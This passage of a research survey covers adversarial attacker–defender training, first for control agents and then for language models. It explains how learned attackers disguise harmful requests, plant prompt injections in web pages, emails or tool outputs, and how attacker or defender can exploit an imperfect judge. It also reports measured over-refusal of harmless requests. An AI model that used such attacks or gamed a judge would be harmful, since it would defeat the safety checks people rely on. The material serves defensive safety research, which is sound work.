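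When Andam and colleagues retrained ATLA without memory in 2026, both versions earned almost twice the 2021 nominal return on the walker, but under the strongest attack they earned less than the 2021 agent. The newer study used a different version of the simulator, a schedule for the adversary's strength and many more attackers, so the cause of the change is unclear. Evidently, ATLA doesn't reduce nominal return by a fixed amount. The study's main comparison also has no plain PPO agent, so it can rank the defences by nominal return but can't show how much any of them lowers it.

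### Tracing the trade-off

A method with an adjustable adversary can produce a range of agents, so one pair of returns doesn't fully describe it. Suppose method A earns 90 without an adversary and 50 with one, while method B earns 80 and 60. Neither method is better on both measures. If training against a stronger adversary changes A's returns to 80 and 65, then A offers the better trade-off when the return without an adversary is 80.

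*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) varied how much of the cheetah's training data came from runs under attack. Plain SAC scored 10,985 with accurate observations and −51 under the worst attack. When the robust method collected all its data without an attacker, its agents kept a high return in the absence of attacks but did far worse under strong ones. These results come from the median seed. Also on the cheetah, agents trained with the reward-preserving attacks of Schott, Gherbi and colleagues outperformed agents trained with attacks of random strength, whether or not they were attacked during testing.

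Training for robustness to altered actions may reduce performance without an adversary even less. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), whose method makes the policy update account for the best adversary's response, reports higher returns than its baselines both with and without attacks. Training with random noise in the actions was less reliable. On the ant task, it protected agents from some learned attacks, but the agents learned more slowly than with plain PPO and did worse under other disturbances.

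*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports performance across a range of disturbance levels, including none. The task is to control a pendulum whose motor reverses direction at random. The robust learner prepares for the worst reversal probability in a range around the expected 10 per cent, without a second network acting as the adversary. With reversal probabilities of 0 and 5 per cent, it earned about the same reward as the ordinary learner, so robustness caused little or no loss of reward when reversals were absent or rare. Its advantage grew at higher probabilities. At 25 per cent, the edge of the range it had prepared for, one version led by 129 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 95 to 164.

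In practice, a designer usually sets the trade-off through the weight $\lambda$ on a robustness penalty, and finds it by trial and error. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose setting a target for worst-case return instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ge d,$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy as it behaves under the worst attack and $d$ is the lowest acceptable return. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the agent misses the target and falls once the agent meets it, so the agent gives up no more nominal return than the target requires. Since neural networks make the worst-case return hard to compute, the method uses estimated bounds in its place.

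Those bounds limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return, but a small gap doesn't guarantee good performance. An agent that ignores its observations has no gap, because false observations can't change its actions, and it will probably fail at the task. The bounds can also be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, one of them limits the gap to the average shift in the policy's action probabilities multiplied by 20,000 times the largest reward. The gap can never exceed 200 times the largest reward, so this bound is informative only when the average shift is below 1 per cent.

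The constraint can also be placed on nominal performance. Classifiers have a well-known trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) looks for the most robust classifier that still meets a chosen level of nominal performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest an informal version for control tasks, in which one picks the strongest adversary that does not substantially reduce nominal return. On the cheetah and humanoid, this rule gives an agent much like one trained with ordinary SAC.

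### Making comparisons fair

A fair comparison includes an agent trained without an adversary for the same number of steps, and it should also count the steps used to train the adversary. If the agent and adversary each train for 2 million steps, the ordinary agent should be tested at both 2 million and 4 million steps. The first test measures how the adversary affects learning from a given amount of the agent's own data, and the second shows whether using the extra simulation for ordinary training would have worked better. Tuning must also be equal. Stanton and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation for tuning and required one group of settings to work on every task.

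A comparison of methods should train agents with each method at several adversary strengths and test every agent at several strengths, including zero. This shows whether a method with a high return when no adversary is present is better or only used a weaker adversary in training.

The test adversaries need to be new, with settings tuned separately against each agent, which takes a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues' tests of six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, not counting the search for good training settings. They also tried a less compute-intensive random search with up to 56 attacker settings, but it never found a stronger attack than the full search. They used the full set of attacks both to choose each defence's settings and to report its final result, which probably makes all the defences look somewhat more robust than they are. Reserving some attackers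 for the final test would avoid this.

Results should cover every seed and show nominal and attacked returns for the same agents. The pendulum study trained ten matched pairs of robust and ordinary agents and tested both agents in each pair on the same 100 random episodes. Taking the difference within each pair removes much of the random variation the two agents share, which makes it easier to detect a drop of a few per cent in nominal return.

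## Attacker and defender training for language models

Developers of large language models use joint adversarial training to make their models harder to misuse. The adversary, called the *attacker*, is a language model that writes prompts meant to cause unsafe behaviour. The agent, called the *defender*, is a language model that learns to respond safely. In a typical round, the attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the defender responds, and a third model, the *judge*, scores how harmful the response is. A high score raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's.

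A judge is a less reliable source of reward than a simulator because it only estimates whether text is harmful, whereas a simulator can measure the distance a hopper has travelled exactly. The attacker or the defender can therefore gain from the judge's mistakes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that rates each response from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful request ($a$), harmful content ($c$) and detail ($d$). The attacker's main reward is $a(c+d)/200$, so it can earn 0.5, half the maximum, for a relevant and detailed response with no harmful content. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) has the judge compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one alone, which may make its errors harder to exploit.

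Attacks on language models also have no natural measure of size that a designer can cap, like the force on a robot's foot. Most of these methods instead reward the attacker for keeping to the request it received.

The defender must also stay helpful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Designers therefore mix harmless requests into training and reward the defender for answering them.

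### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model as both attacker and defender. Training starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites each request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender responds to the rewritten version. Both roles update the same parameters at the same time.

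They prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the attacker, $\pi$ is the defender, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is the judge's score, which is negative for harmful responses. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores 0. The defender can then guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. If the defender's response to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the return below the value, which can't happen at a Nash equilibrium. Every response at equilibrium is therefore safe, at least according to the judge.

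The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful defender. If the attacker has a prompt to which no response scores above 0, refusing everything is also an equilibrium policy. The training rewards are designed to prevent this. The defender gains one amount if its response is harmless and loses it if the response is harmful. It gains a second amount if it correctly chooses whether to refuse and loses it otherwise. If both amounts are 1, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts earns 2 on both. The attacker gets the opposite rewards, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. The attacker is also rewarded for preserving the original intent, and the defender has no matching penalty, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

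One of the five models they trained was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. Before training, harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public test set, succeeded against it 74 per cent of the time. Training the defender alone on fixed attacks cut this to 51 per cent, while self-play cut it to 37 per cent. Safety also improved when measured by judges not used in training, so the gains don't come only from exploiting one judge.

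An automated attack system that adapts its prompts over several turns was harder to resist, succeeding 76 per cent of the time before self-play and 66 per cent afterwards. That system did not train against the defender, so the result still does not measure the defender's return against a fresh adversary.

### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is the counterpart of lost nominal return. Researchers usually measure it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model almost stopped giving harmful responses, but the share of harmless requests it answered in the XSTest test fell from 92 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

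Bullwinkel and colleagues compared joint training methods on the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B. Their own method updates the attacker and defender in turn.

| Training method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-play with one model | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Pairwise preferences | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
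| Alternating, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Alternating, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

No method is best in every column. Moving from the 7B to the 14B attacker made the defender safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, much as a stronger adversary can lower a robot's nominal return. However, each result for alternating training comes from a single run.

The self-play row, which comes from an evaluation by Paulus and colleagues, also conflicts with the original study. In that study, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that self-play raised XSTest compliance on the same base model from 95 to 96 per cent. The two evaluations may have used different versions or settings of the method. Either way, one published figure is not enough to establish how much over-refusal a method causes.

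A model can also become less helpful without refusing more requests. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B by self-play alone, it still answered 97 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests. But its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Training the defender alone caused a similar drop, so joint training was probably not the cause. Adding practice on ordinary requests restored the win rate to 38 per cent but made the model somewhat less safe.

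### Attacker strength and block length

An attacker that starts out too weak can stall training. Bullwinkel and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an attacker makes 16 attempts and earns 1 for each success. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The defender has little to learn from such attacks either, since it already resists them.

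When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The opposite happened on the sparse cartpole, where the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first. In tests with three seeds, skipping this stage raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 22 to 32 per cent and made results much more variable.

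They also compared their usual schedule, which switches sides every 10 steps, with one that switches after every step. Both keep the update ratio at 1. The success rate was higher when switching after every step, at 22.9 per cent compared with 21.8 on WildJailbreak and 28.2 per cent compared with 22.9 on a collection of attacks from the internet. Both differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so switching more often had no clear effect. Over-refusal was about the same under both schedules.

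### Where attacker diversity is lost

A defender that sees only a few kinds of attack may overfit to them, as agents in games and control tasks do. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attackers became repetitive during training, and suggest that this explains why the defender was weak against the attacks gathered from the internet.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three runs of joint training, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the defender. Training lasted 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates followed by one defender update. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, with no reward for variety.

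After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test requests. A separate model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks written for request $b$, *attack diversity retention* is

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

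A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. Diversity at first rose well above 1 in two of the three runs, but the runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4 per cent to 58–85 per cent.

Some of the decline occurred because the attacks became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72. Sorting attacks into broad families can completely hide the loss of diversity. Two runs lost about the same amount of diversity, but the largest family accounted for 79 per cent of the successes in the last training batch of one run and no more than 32 per cent in the other.

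All three runs used joint training, so they can't show whether it caused the loss. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) adds three runs to test this. One repeats the joint training, one freezes the defender, and one keeps joint training but halves the attacker's learning rate. The paper also reanalyses the three earlier runs, so the two November 2026 papers share data and do not independently confirm each other. The table gives results after 12 and 24 attacker updates, with success measured against the untrained defender.

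| | Joint training | Frozen defender | Joint, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker lost about half of its diversity even when the defender never changed, so this loss can occur without joint training. The most likely cause is the attacker's own optimisation, because a reward for success alone favours using only the most successful kind of attack. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time against a fixed defender and another succeeds 50 per cent of the time. An attacker that uses the first kind with probability $p$ has an average success rate of $0.5+0.1p$, which is highest when it never uses the second kind.

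The training records fit this explanation. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. In the new runs, attacks that resembled a previous successful attack were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, and the advantage was similar whether or not the defender had changed. However, Tava did not test a reward for variety or measure whether each update made the successful attacks more probable. The advantage might also come from bias in the judge rather than real weaknesses in the defender.

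Tava concludes that updating the defender delays the loss of diversity by about six attacker updates, because diversity first fell below 0.75 at update 16 with joint training and at update 10 with a frozen defender. The earlier runs weaken this conclusion, because they also used joint training but fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. The new joint and frozen runs also differed by update 2, before the first defender update, so some of the gap between them is chance.

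Halving the learning rate mostly slowed the attacker. When 40 to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.75 at the halved rate and 0.93 in ordinary joint training. So the slower attacker had lost more diversity by the time it reached that success rate, although these averages come from very few checkpoints.

The defender in these experiments may also have been too weak to test joint training properly. Each defender update took about 12 gradient steps, while two attacker updates took about 127 in the earlier runs. The attacker therefore took more than 10 gradient steps for each defender step, although the nominal update ratio was 2. Near the end of joint training, 57 to 65 per cent of training attacks succeeded against the current defender, about the same as the 51 to 67 per cent that succeeded against the frozen one. A defender that learned faster might force the attacker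 to keep changing. The defender's updates caused little over-refusal, adding at most two refusals across 56 ordinary requests, but ordinary requests are an easy test.

In experiments by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, joint training preserved the variety of attacks only when the models also reasoned privately before writing each prompt. With private reasoning, 86 per cent of the attacker's prompts used one tactic against a fixed defender, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent under self-play. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all.

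*Active Attacks* (2026) also tries to keep the attacker exploring by periodically retraining the defender. Rewarding randomness directly has been less successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues added an entropy bonus while training an attacker against a fixed defender, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The bonus raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut their success rate from 84 to 73 per cent. Most of the added variety was in the wording, because the bonus applied to individual words rather than the overall approach. A larger bonus made the attacker incoherent.

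### AgentSafeEvo: attacking models that use tools

Some language models search files, send messages and run programs, so an unsafe action can do harm even if the final reply looks innocent. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker to build whole tasks for such a model, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. The attacker and the model it targets both start from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The attacker first learns from about 20,000 examples how to build valid tasks.

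Joint training then uses 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless starting points. The attacker builds several tasks from each, and the defender attempts every task several times. A judge gives the defender 1 or −1 for safety and another 1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. Each iteration updates both models on the same batch of runs.

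These rewards discourage over-refusal but don't fully separate good behaviour from bad. On a task that mixes legitimate and harmful instructions, a defender that refuses everything earns $1-1=0$, and one that completes the legitimate work but also obeys the harmful instruction earns 0 too. Only a defender that does the work safely earns 2.

The attacker does best by building a task on which the defender always scores −2, but GRPO can't learn from a task where every attempt gets the same reward. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks where the defender's results vary. For task $i$ among those built from one starting point, the weight is

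$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, $\bar\sigma$ is the average over the tasks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\lambda=0.5$, tasks with standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weights multiply the advantages of both models. This resembles the success-rate score $p(1-p)$ described earlier. However, a task can also get a high weight because the judge scores it inconsistently.

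The next table shows the effect of updating the attacker separately from the effect of the weights. The frozen attacker was trained only on the initial examples. MSB's combined score measures resistance to attack and task performance. The last two rows measure general ability with no attack.

| Test | Before training | Frozen attacker | Joint, no weights | Joint with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
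| Agent-SafetyBench, attacks that succeed | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| MSB, attacks that succeed | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| MSB, combined score | 28.1 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 46.0 |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop, accuracy | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

Updating the attacker and adding the weights each improved every score. On a third general test, which checks whether the model calls tools correctly, accuracy stayed at about 66 per cent. The defender therefore became safer with no sign of becoming less capable in general, probably partly because the attacker's tasks also gave it practice using tools.

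When the weights applied only to the attacker's updates, the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1 per cent, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.1 per cent. Choosing a method by attack success alone would have selected this version despite its lower accuracy.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also made a cross-play matrix from attackers and defenders saved during training. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of a training cycle. The final attacker succeeded 93 per cent of the time against the original defender and 50 per cent against the final one. A new attacker might do better against the final defender.

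### A pool of defenders

A frozen attacker can be much stronger than the one in that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained at the same time as a varied set of defender models, using compute comparable to some of the company's largest reinforcement learning and fine-tuning runs. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and for completing their original task. OpenAI then froze the attacker and used it to generate attacks for training a new model, GPT-5.6.

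This arrangement resembles the opponent pools described earlier, except that the pool trains the adversary instead of the agent. An attacker that faces many defenders gains less from a trick that works on only one of them. OpenAI does not compare this attacker with one trained against a single defender, so the pool's effect is unknown.

The main version of GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it was trained against GPT-Red, so this figure doesn't measure how well it resists a new adversary. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, it failed about a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI checked for over-refusal and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.
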